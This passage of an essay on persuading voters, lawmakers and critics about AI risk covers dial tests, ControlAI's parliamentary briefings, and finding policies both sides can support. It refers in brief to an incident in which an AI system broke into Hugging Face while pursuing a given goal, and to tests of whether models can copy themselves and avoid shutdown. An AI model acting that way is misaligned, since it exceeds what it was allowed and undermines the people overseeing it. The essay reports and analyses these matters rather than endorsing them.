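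Much of this dispute is about whether an AI can "go rogue" without wanting anything, like the dispute over whether Stockfish wants to win. The incident is good evidence that a capable system can take a harmful step nobody asked for while pursuing a goal it was given. It is much weaker evidence on whether such a system would resist being switched off, and Khlaaf could be right that better engineering would have contained it. An advocate can use the incident against a critic who says AI only ever does what people intend, but it could support either side in a debate with a critic who says engineers will learn to contain AI.

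### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

By September 2026 most American voters saw some danger in AI, whatever priority they gave it. In the weeks before, Engagious had used dial tests to try out messages about AI risk on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these tests, people turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message, and then discuss it.

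In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who ran the companies building the technology, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Scenarios that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

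The script that worked began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and a sense that AI was dehumanising. It then moved to the break-in, as an emerging problem, and to future dangers, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI threatening humanity by itself. It ended with specific rules, such as safety tests, reports of serious incidents and a way to turn off AI in a crisis. Engagious had expected concern about current problems to be enough to make listeners take the future dangers seriously, but found that they needed a real example in between.

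That finding qualifies the advice to start with present harms. In the first round, worry about jobs did not by itself lead to worry about catastrophe, at least among conservatives. The break-in may have worked because it was easy to picture, which would fit the research in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises speakers to point to real incidents, avoid jargon and first ask what the other person thinks. It also suggests that worries about unemployment are often worries about losing control of one's life, which is close to the fear of human disempowerment. But Ron Theusch, the truck driver who feared self-driving trucks, might agree that he felt powerless without having thought about superintelligence.

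These tests call for caution because dial tests use small groups, there was no comparison group, and the participants in August may have differed from those in July. The script also changed in other ways between the rounds. In August, Engagious acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction, and it dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had tested poorly because users didn't think AI was making *them* dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. News about AI may also have made people more receptive by August, though few had heard about the break-in itself.

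Engagious tested an opposing script, but it was full of optimistic claims about longer lives, plentiful food and endlessly patient tutors, which participants mostly disbelieved. The summary describes no test in which someone answered the Hugging Face story as Khlaaf or Buckley did. Listeners horrified by machines escaping might be less so after hearing that OpenAI had relaxed its controls. The summary also doesn't name the client who paid for the research, but the client probably wanted a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, since the summary recommends one.

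### Whether conservatives need a different argument

After these tests, conservatives began hearing a different message from their own leaders. President Trump wrote of an "AI Hoax" by the radical left and compared it to global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026). His adviser David Sacks repeated the charge, but Steve Bannon, another Trump ally, agreed with Bernie Sanders that it was too dangerous to go on without a plan.

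Early signs suggest that many Republican voters have not followed Trump. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) describes an October poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, in which majorities of Republicans in Iowa (59%), Michigan (60%) and Ohio (54%) agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. Those figures were only a few points below the ones for all voters. One of the poll's two sponsors campaigns for strong AI rules. Without a poll from the same states before Trump's remarks, we also can't tell whether he changed any minds.

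Psychologists have a technique for such divisions called moral reframing, in which a speaker argues for a position by appealing to the listener's values, which the speaker may not share. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in "The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes" (2013). Most environmental messages are about harm and care, which matter especially to liberals. When Feinberg and Willer instead presented pollution as contamination and the environment as something to keep pure, conservatives' support for environmental protection rose almost to the level of liberals'. In "From Gulf to Bridge" (2015), they found a similar effect on other subjects. For example, conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that same-sex couples were proud and patriotic Americans. They also found that people rarely argue this way unprompted. Fewer than one in ten liberals who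 tried to persuade conservatives appealed to conservative values, and conservatives appealed to liberal values no more often.

Neither paper was about AI, but an advocate has tried something similar. Speaking to national conservatives, he said superintelligence would ruin five things they cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Only the first is the extinction argument. The other four are different harms, so he had mostly changed the risk under discussion, not just the moral reason for caring about it. Readers who shared his fear of AI objected that he wanted to keep the issue out of party politics but had blamed liberals for it. One warned that liberals who heard how AI might be used against conservatives could decide to build it. Another thought his account of AI and marriage relied on stereotypes, because the main companies already train their models to refuse sexual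 role-play.

An argument designed for one party will reach the other, especially online, but in Feinberg and Willer's experiments nobody from the other party heard it. The Guardrails Alliance, a political group allied with the Democrats, faces the same difficulty. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, its head told Holzman that the group had tested messages on both Republicans and Democrats and found a shared frustration about who gets to make choices. One resulting narrative attacks "AI oligarchs and their political allies". Republicans may well resent the oligarchs, but the narrative also attacks people many of them voted for.

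Engagious's sequence appealed to both sides without separate moral arguments, so speakers may not need to tailor how they describe the danger, though tailoring may matter more when they propose a remedy. Conservatives in the dial tests accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. In the May poll described in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet most of the conservative men in Engagious's groups who feared that China wouldn't restrain itself favoured a binding international agreement, so explaining why rules need other countries' consent might persuade more conservatives.

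### Fearful and hopeful articles

A master's student at Oxford, who posted the results under the name Johanna, tested how 1,200 Americans responded to warnings about AI with different emotional tones. One group read nothing. The others read one of three articles, all of which said that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article stopped there, the hopeful one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

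The fearful article raised readers' sense of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. The article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which offset part of its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. A summary on the forum where the results appeared nonetheless presented the hopeful article's having the highest average as a finding. Johanna's analysis suggests why hope might help. People supported regulation more if they thought it would work, and the hopeful article gave them reasons to think so.

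The author asks readers to treat the study with caution because it tested too many things without clear hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Lightspeed Grants paid for part of the research. Even so, unlike best-worst rankings, the experiment had a comparison group, and reading about extinction made people more supportive of regulation.

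*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a later British trial, in which the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because a warning about extinction may do more than no warning but less than a warning about something closer to home. Supporting a regulator in a survey is also easier than taking action.

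The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. In the main round of the AI Impacts survey, which asked for a probability before and after, only 20% raised their estimates. People who are asked whether a warning they just read made them more worried may say yes to be polite.

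### Telling British lawmakers about extinction

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has briefed British politicians directly on extinction risk. Leticia García Martínez leads this work and described it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026). Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, usually with a colleague. About 42% were for members of the House of Commons, 35% for members of the Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

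These lawmakers knew far less about AI than Field's experts. In the early briefings, 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staffer said ChatGPT was useful only for chicken recipes, which weren't very good. Few lawmakers had staff with time to learn more.

ControlAI asked the lawmakers to sign a statement. Staffers and MPs who saw it in advance said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but by May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 7% of MPs had signed. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting later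 did. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they invited ControlAI to comment on their draft, but Fortune (2026) also reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign.

García Martínez relies on other people's authority. She thinks that if she simply told a lawmaker that AI could cause human extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she would have to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. So she first shows lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them read the names of the scientists and company heads who signed it. She then explains why developers can't fully control what a trained system does.

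García Martínez also argues from what lawmakers already accept. Engineers have to show that a bridge will hold, and drug companies have to test their products before selling them, so AI companies should have to meet strict standards too. A lawmaker who disagrees must say that the existing standards are too strict or that AI isn't comparable. A sceptic would say AI isn't comparable, since people have seen bridges collapse but have never seen a superintelligence escape. García Martínez's own concern is that she finds a conversation with a busy politician can easily stay on bridges and never get to AI.

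After an alarming opening, she answers lawmakers' objections on their own terms. To those who suspect that executives are exaggerating the risks to attract investment, she mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, and she suggests asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm. Others assume that a machine must be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers, and she recommends correcting this before it derails the discussion.

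The 125 politicians who signed the statement don't necessarily expect AI to threaten extinction. The statement says that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, which is true whatever one thinks of the risk. It also says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. A politician could sign it out of worry about cyberattacks. Fortune described the campaign as being about a threat to national and global security, and many signatories may have understood it that way.

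The later signatures are also weaker evidence that the argument persuades lawmakers than the earlier ones. García Martínez found the first ten supporters very hard to get. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, and politicians found it easier to join people they trusted. This is good campaigning, but someone who signs because a friend did may not have found the briefing convincing. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting may have been more interested than most. ControlAI didn't try opening some meetings with jobs or deepfakes for comparison, so we know that extinction worked much better than the staffers had predicted, but not whether it worked better than those topics would have.

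The campaign has influenced what Parliament discusses. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows Lord Fairfax opening a debate on 8 January by thanking ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He relied on a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills of this kind very rarely become law. Ministers have more power to change policy, but by lgonza's count they held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

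### Lawmakers in Washington

The American experience is more mixed. At a round table described by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, the Republican congressman Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". One expert replied that he didn't think AI was going to kill us, and another warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security.

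Advocates' reputation can also count against them in Washington. *Transformer*, a publication about AI, reports that many people there associate AI safety with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful reasoning and that funded much early work on AI risk. Its article *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who said that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists "are the devil". Someone with that view may reject an argument without examining it.

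Advocates in Washington also disagree about how much the word "extinction" adds. One has argued that American policymakers see little difference between AI that kills everyone and AI that causes a national security crisis, since either would be serious enough to need their attention. But he added that neither phrase explains how the danger arises. A politician who hears "national security" may think of China and conclude that America should build faster, as many in Washington already believe. Competition with China is among the main influences on American AI policy, though a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' groups found more public support for guardrails than for beating China (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

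British and American politicians soon want to know what to do. One British parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to say he could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. She now mentions possible actions much earlier. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025) makes the same point about Washington, where policymakers already knew AI was important and needed to hear what America should do about it.

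### Whose word counts, and for what

The appeal to authority that helped García Martínez has a poor record elsewhere. It did worst of the eleven arguments in the AI Impacts survey, though its wording may have been the reason, and the heads of AI companies didn't sway conservatives in the first dial tests. Lawmakers may respond differently because they have to take positions on dozens of subjects they can't study, so they are used to relying on experts. A list of famous names also protects them if a journalist asks why they signed, and voters don't need that protection. AI researchers can judge many of the arguments for themselves, and they know that Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award, disagree about the danger.

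How much an audience has to believe also depends on what the advocate wants from it. A researcher deciding whether to spend five years on alignment needs to be fairly sure that the problem is real and that the work could help. A lawmaker deciding whether to require companies to report serious incidents may only need to believe that such incidents happen. Voters seldom have to make a decision that is only about AI, and many can believe in the danger for years without acting on it.

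The Hugging Face break-in is unusual because it gives researchers, voters and lawmakers each something to respond to. An engineer can recognise specification gaming, a voter can picture a machine escaping, and a lawmaker can propose a rule in response. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) describes how such attacks kept Congress's attention on AI that autumn, when Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for "kill switch" provisions in federal law. But all three could take the incident seriously and still disagree about the risk of extinction. For example, the engineer might decide that OpenAI needed a better test environment, and the lawmaker might require one.

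## Agreeing on policy without agreeing on the risk

After the Hugging Face break-in, an advocate might want a law on reporting such incidents because he fears that people will lose control of AI. A critic might want the same law because she thinks OpenAI's engineers were careless. They can both support it without settling whether AI could end humanity. So besides answering a critic or reframing the question, an advocate can leave the disagreement unresolved and look for measures that both sides would support for different reasons.

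### How people can share a law but not a reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people who disagree sharply about basic values can still make law because they often reach an "incompletely theorized agreement". They accept a particular result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper principles. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species whether they think we have duties to nature, want to keep ecosystems stable, or hope an obscure species might yield a medicine.

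People can also agree on a principle but not on what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about abortion. Rawls was more interested in that pattern, while Sunstein concentrates on agreement about particular results. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific.

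One of Sunstein's examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence of how small differences in punishment affected crime. The commission was able to agree on guidelines by giving up on both theories and relying mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein admits that this may have preserved past judges' ignorance or prejudice, so the commission's agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were good.

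A narrow ruling is easier on the losing side because the judge decides against them without saying that their whole outlook is mistaken. Similarly, Pinker can support independent audits of AI without taking back the word "preposterous".

Sunstein's examples are mostly disputes about values, and he thinks it right to challenge a conviction that rests on a demonstrable error of fact. The dispute over AI is largely about facts, but it is hard to settle before agreeing on policy because nobody can yet demonstrate what AI will do by 2100. The forecasters who discussed the question in 2023 barely moved closer to agreement.

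### Applying the idea to AI

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers agree on policy without first agreeing on the risk. These same groups argue over whether talk of extinction is a distraction. Stix and Maas thought such agreements suitable when the disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody can resolve it soon or because people lack the time to work through it, and when the groups share an urgent practical problem.

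They suggest four areas where the groups could work together: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules on military AI, protection against AI-enabled disinformation, and limits on surveillance and manipulation. People worried about the present might want the limits on surveillance and manipulation to protect privacy, while people worried about the distant future might want them because a government with such tools could make its own values permanent.

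Stix and Maas also give three warnings. An agreement may be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know which future question will divide them. It is a stopgap, and reaching it too soon may end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a different policy. And a carelessly worded agreement may say only that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which both groups can accept because it commits nobody to anything. To avoid such vagueness, Stix and Maas suggest agreeing on concrete measures, such as certifying products that pass named tests.

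Other researchers have argued that the two groups have less to disagree about than they think. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, thought that working together on research norms, technical design and policy would achieve more than arguing over which period matters. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, proposed replacing the split with four scales, which Stix and Maas summarise as how capable the AI is and how distant, how certain and how extreme its impacts are. A researcher who studies whether today's models could help someone make a virus is working on present systems and an extreme harm, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits.

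Thorburn and colleagues wrote *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) after an open letter calling for a six-month pause had set the two groups against each other. They say both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability for the harms AI does, and both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously. In their account, the main real disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. They warn that sorting people into two camps leaves fewer "surprising validators", people whose support for a measure carries weight because it is unexpected.

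These proposals are promising for people like Gebru, who already want governments to restrain AI companies, but less useful with critics who want no restraint. Stix and Maas acknowledge that their argument assumes AI policy is urgent, and that others might contest this. *AI as Normal Technology* and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, are therefore harder tests of these proposals.

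### The common ground between two forecasts

In late 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor. It grew out of a workshop in July, where some of them spent two days looking for a strong disagreement about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

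The statement has eleven points. The table lists the ones where the authors also recorded a remaining disagreement. They use "strong AGI" to mean systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper.

| Subject | What they agreed on | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI will be a normal technology before it, and would not be normal if it came within a decade | Whether it will come that soon, and whether anyone could build it without long feedback from the real world |
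| Test scores | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this says about doing real jobs |
| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Alignment | It is unsolved, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not control them autonomously | Whether AI could safely take on such responsibilities later |
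| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would progress rapidly at all |

They also agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers need better protection. They wanted governments to employ people who understand the technology, and they thought AI's spread through the economy was generally good. They expected AI would still fail at some simple errands in 2029.

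All five thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so if mathematics counts as science, they were all wrong. None of their policy proposals depended on that forecast, so the proposals are as defensible as before. This is a good argument for agreeing on measures instead of predictions.

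The authors didn't compromise on their forecasts either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Both sides could still call for audits because each wanted them for its own reasons. But the statement doesn't mention a pause, and five people who chose to write together probably found it easier to agree than most would.

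### Safety researchers, accelerationists and Pinker

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. The statement says Anthropic warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

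According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and leaders of the campaign group PauseAI. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus also signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against several of the movements behind AI safety. So did Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, whom Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) describes as one of the voices of accelerationism.

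Signing evidently hadn't changed Pinker's mind, because five days later he published his long answer to Alexander. The text he signed didn't require him to change it. Its opening charge is that Anthropic's conduct contradicts the company's own warnings, and a person can make that charge whether or not the warnings are true. This is Locke's kind of argument, so it gives someone who never believed the warnings no evidence about whether AI will escape control.

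The signatories' reasons could therefore differ widely. In The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Tegmark accuses the company's leaders of driving a race that they themselves say could end in extinction. An accelerationist could object instead to one company amassing power. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports a more specific complaint, that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. Anyone can check that complaint, and people who don't fear the harm the pledge was meant to prevent can still think it was bad to break it.

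But the statement proposes no policy. PauseAI's leaders want development to stop and Verdon wants it to speed up, so they could hardly have agreed on one. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, says that the safety groups behind the statement want governments to control chips and restrict research. That summary is slanted, but the article is right that condemning Anthropic doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. The statement's advice to investors also had little visible effect, since the share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record.

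### Whether the same measures serve both views

The case for setting the disagreement aside has four premises:

1. People won't settle how great the risk is before they have to make decisions about AI.
2. Postponing those decisions would be costly.
3. The same measures serve people who think the risk large and people who think it small.
4. People will keep supporting a measure even though their reasons differ.

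The forecasting study supports the first premise, and the summer's incidents support the second, at least for rules on security. The third is the weakest, because it is true of only some measures.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a person supports a measure if its benefits exceed its cost. The benefits are the everyday good it does plus the expected loss from catastrophe that it prevents. That expected loss is the chance of catastrophe, times the share of that chance the measure removes, times the loss from a catastrophe, set here at 10,000 units. In the table, the 20% and 0.12% chances are the two groups' final medians from the forecasting study, and all the other figures are invented.

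| Measure | Cost | Everyday benefit | Share of risk removed | Total benefit if the chance is 20% | Total benefit if the chance is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 1 | 2 | 1% | 22 | 2.1 |
| A halt to frontier training | 100 | 5 | 50% | 1,005 | 11 |

The everyday benefits of testing are enough to justify it, so both people support it whatever their estimates of catastrophe. A halt makes sense only to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 1.9%. The two could also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. A sceptic who counted it as about 16 times worse than this threshold assumes, perhaps because she gave great weight to future generations, would support the halt even at 0.12%.

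### Outside testing

Outside testing and incident reporting come close to this ideal. People who fear losing control want early signs of it, and people who expect society to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, need failures to come to light so that they can be corrected. People in the summer's dial tests backed specific rules whether or not they feared catastrophe. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give independent evaluators the sort of access employees have, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026). Testing also produces evidence about the disagreement itself, which few other policies do.

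The think tank CFG looked for such measures more systematically. It assessed policies for Europe against five scenarios, including a US-China arms race and a market dominated by a few companies, and identified twenty that it thought would do well in all five. This suggests that such measures aren't rare. But CFG was looking for policies that would pass, so we can't tell from its list whether it includes the measures that matter most for preventing catastrophe.

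Some accelerationists reject even outside testing. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* argues that the cost of complying would shut out small companies and that the evaluators would all belong to the same circle as the people they evaluate. Exempting small developers would address the first objection, and letting companies choose among evaluators with different outlooks might address some of the second, but neither would satisfy someone who objects to any supervision.

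Supporters may also have different tests in mind. One wants to know whether a model can copy itself to another server, and another wants to know whether it discriminates against job applicants. A regulator may have money for only one of these tests. Supporters may disagree even more about what should happen when a model fails. Blocking its release is much more expensive than publishing the result, and a law that requires only "appropriate action" would be the vague agreement that Stix and Maas warned about.

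### A halt to frontier training

A halt divides people because its downside is large and certain, while its main benefit depends on the disputed risk. WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) explains that accelerationists expect AI to bring medical advances and higher living standards, so they see a halt as giving those up. Many also fear that China would take the lead. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* counters that Chinese developers often copy American models, so a slowdown in America would probably slow them too. If that is right, a slowdown has a smaller downside, which could win over some people who haven't changed their estimate of the risk. Advocates can look for more arguments like this, but the downside would have to be much smaller to persuade someone who puts the risk at 0.12%.

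Broad coalitions have nevertheless supported what sounds like a halt. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes an October 2025 appeal by more than 1,000 people, including Prince Harry and a former US national security adviser. The appeal called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes the same demand, and the Future of Life Institute lists faith groups, conservative media voices, labour unions and progressive groups among those who issued it.

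These coalitions cross party lines, and their members may have different worries about superintelligence, such as jobs, faith or extinction. But most of their members already see something to fear. A ban on superintelligence also differs from a halt to training today's most powerful models. A critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible or a century away gives up little by supporting a ban, unless the ban would be enforced by limiting the computing power that companies may use now. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the 2025 appeal was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but others who signed may have thought they were asking for a ban.

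### When the cost rises

One objection to the fourth premise, that support will last, is that people who support a measure for different reasons will stop agreeing on it as soon as its cost rises. In the invented example, if the cost of testing rose from 1 to 4, the sceptic would withdraw her support, because testing is worth only 2.1 to her. The advocate would support it up to a cost of 22. The cost could rise in this way if tests came to take six months instead of two weeks, or if a rival country's companies didn't have to run them. The advocate would then have to make the argument about catastrophe that he had put off, to someone who had never heard it from him and might feel misled.

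The objection is sound, but shared reasons don't guarantee lasting support either. Anthropic's leaders say they believe in the danger, but the company still dropped its commitment to pause. A law may last longer than a pledge, whatever its supporters believe, because repealing it takes effort and companies that have paid to comply have less reason to fight it.

Advocates and critics can also make a later quarrel less likely by agreeing in advance what to do if a test gives a particular result. Sunstein thinks that agreements without a full theory leave room for people to change their minds as facts come in, and a test result is such a fact. But even if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics in the forecasting study would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 1%. At that probability, the halt in the example would be worth 55 to a sceptic and would still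 cost 100. She might accept stricter security or a delay to that one model, but the advocate would have to persuade her that the risk is higher to win her support for a halt.

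## Doubts about motives and the honesty of reframing

A critic who supports a law for her own reasons still has to trust that the advocate working with her is honest about his. Many critics lacked that trust in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public post saying that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him. Much of the response was about what Coxon, Hubinger and their employers stood to gain.

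### Warnings as marketing

Some critics think that people who warn about AI risk don't believe their own warnings. Others say only that the warnings help to sell AI, sincere or not. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) takes the milder view. He grants that the risk may be real, but argues that companies seeking enormous investment need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Serazio is a professor of communication who studies advertising and has no obvious stake in an AI company.

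Richard Seymour, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026), also thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. He calls their warnings "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. He thinks the warnings are mistaken as well as profitable, because in his view a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does.

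Andrew Ng is harsher. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he told a conference in New Delhi that fear brings companies publicity and convinces investors that the technology must be powerful, and he repeated his 2023 charge about free rival models. Ng founded DeepLearning.AI and co-founded Coursera, which both sell courses, so he benefits when people want to learn about AI and can use it cheaply.

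The companies' history gives the charge some support. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* reports that in 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it with no result except more curiosity about OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its model Mythos because it feared what hackers might do with it. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing", but Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that OpenAI soon restricted a security tool of its own. OpenAI may have copied a sales technique, or both companies may have found a real danger. Mythos had discovered unknown flaws in several operating systems, so Anthropic's warning also accurately described the product.

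Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, thinks AI companies have good reason not to use warnings of extinction as marketing. Such warnings lead politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow fast to justify their valuations and sell shares. If the warnings are marketing, he writes, they are a massive failure. A technology company sponsors part of his newsletter, which might incline him to see the industry's side, though he also dismisses industry employees' estimates of the chance of extinction as guesswork.

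Polls support part of his argument. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults in which 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. But Ng's claim is about investors, not voters. Kantrowitz thought the warnings could hurt both companies' plans to sell shares. taz's *Panikmache der KI-Firmen*, a German column, says OpenAI did postpone its sale over safety concerns, though the column still suspects a marketing motive. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised a record sum. Its sale shows that two months of alarm didn't drive investors away, but they may have bought despite the warnings, so it doesn't show that fear attracts investment.

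Kantrowitz considers former employees separately. Someone who resigns and speaks out can hope for podcast appearances, a book deal and a job with a campaign group, though he doesn't think this invalidates what they say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares Coxon's fears, adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, so most of those who do it in public have already left. A company that wanted to spread the message would be unlikely to do that. Still, Hubinger spoke out while working for Anthropic, and a company might want the message spread only by people it trusts.

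### Warnings as a bid for regulation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

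People on each side had money at stake. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* points out that Sacks is a venture capitalist. Light rules usually suit the companies that venture capitalists back. Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", but he told Fortune (2025) that his firm had invested in it.

The charge makes economic sense, since the cost of complying with a rule can hurt small companies most. According to The Dossier, Vice President Vance asked why the largest companies were begging the government to regulate them. The answer depends on whom a rule would bind. A limit on training the most powerful models would first affect Anthropic and OpenAI, and would barely affect a start-up that built a scheduling tool on someone else's model. Requiring every developer to have a licence would burden the start-up more. Anyone can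 check which companies a bill would burden most without knowing Dario Amodei's motives.

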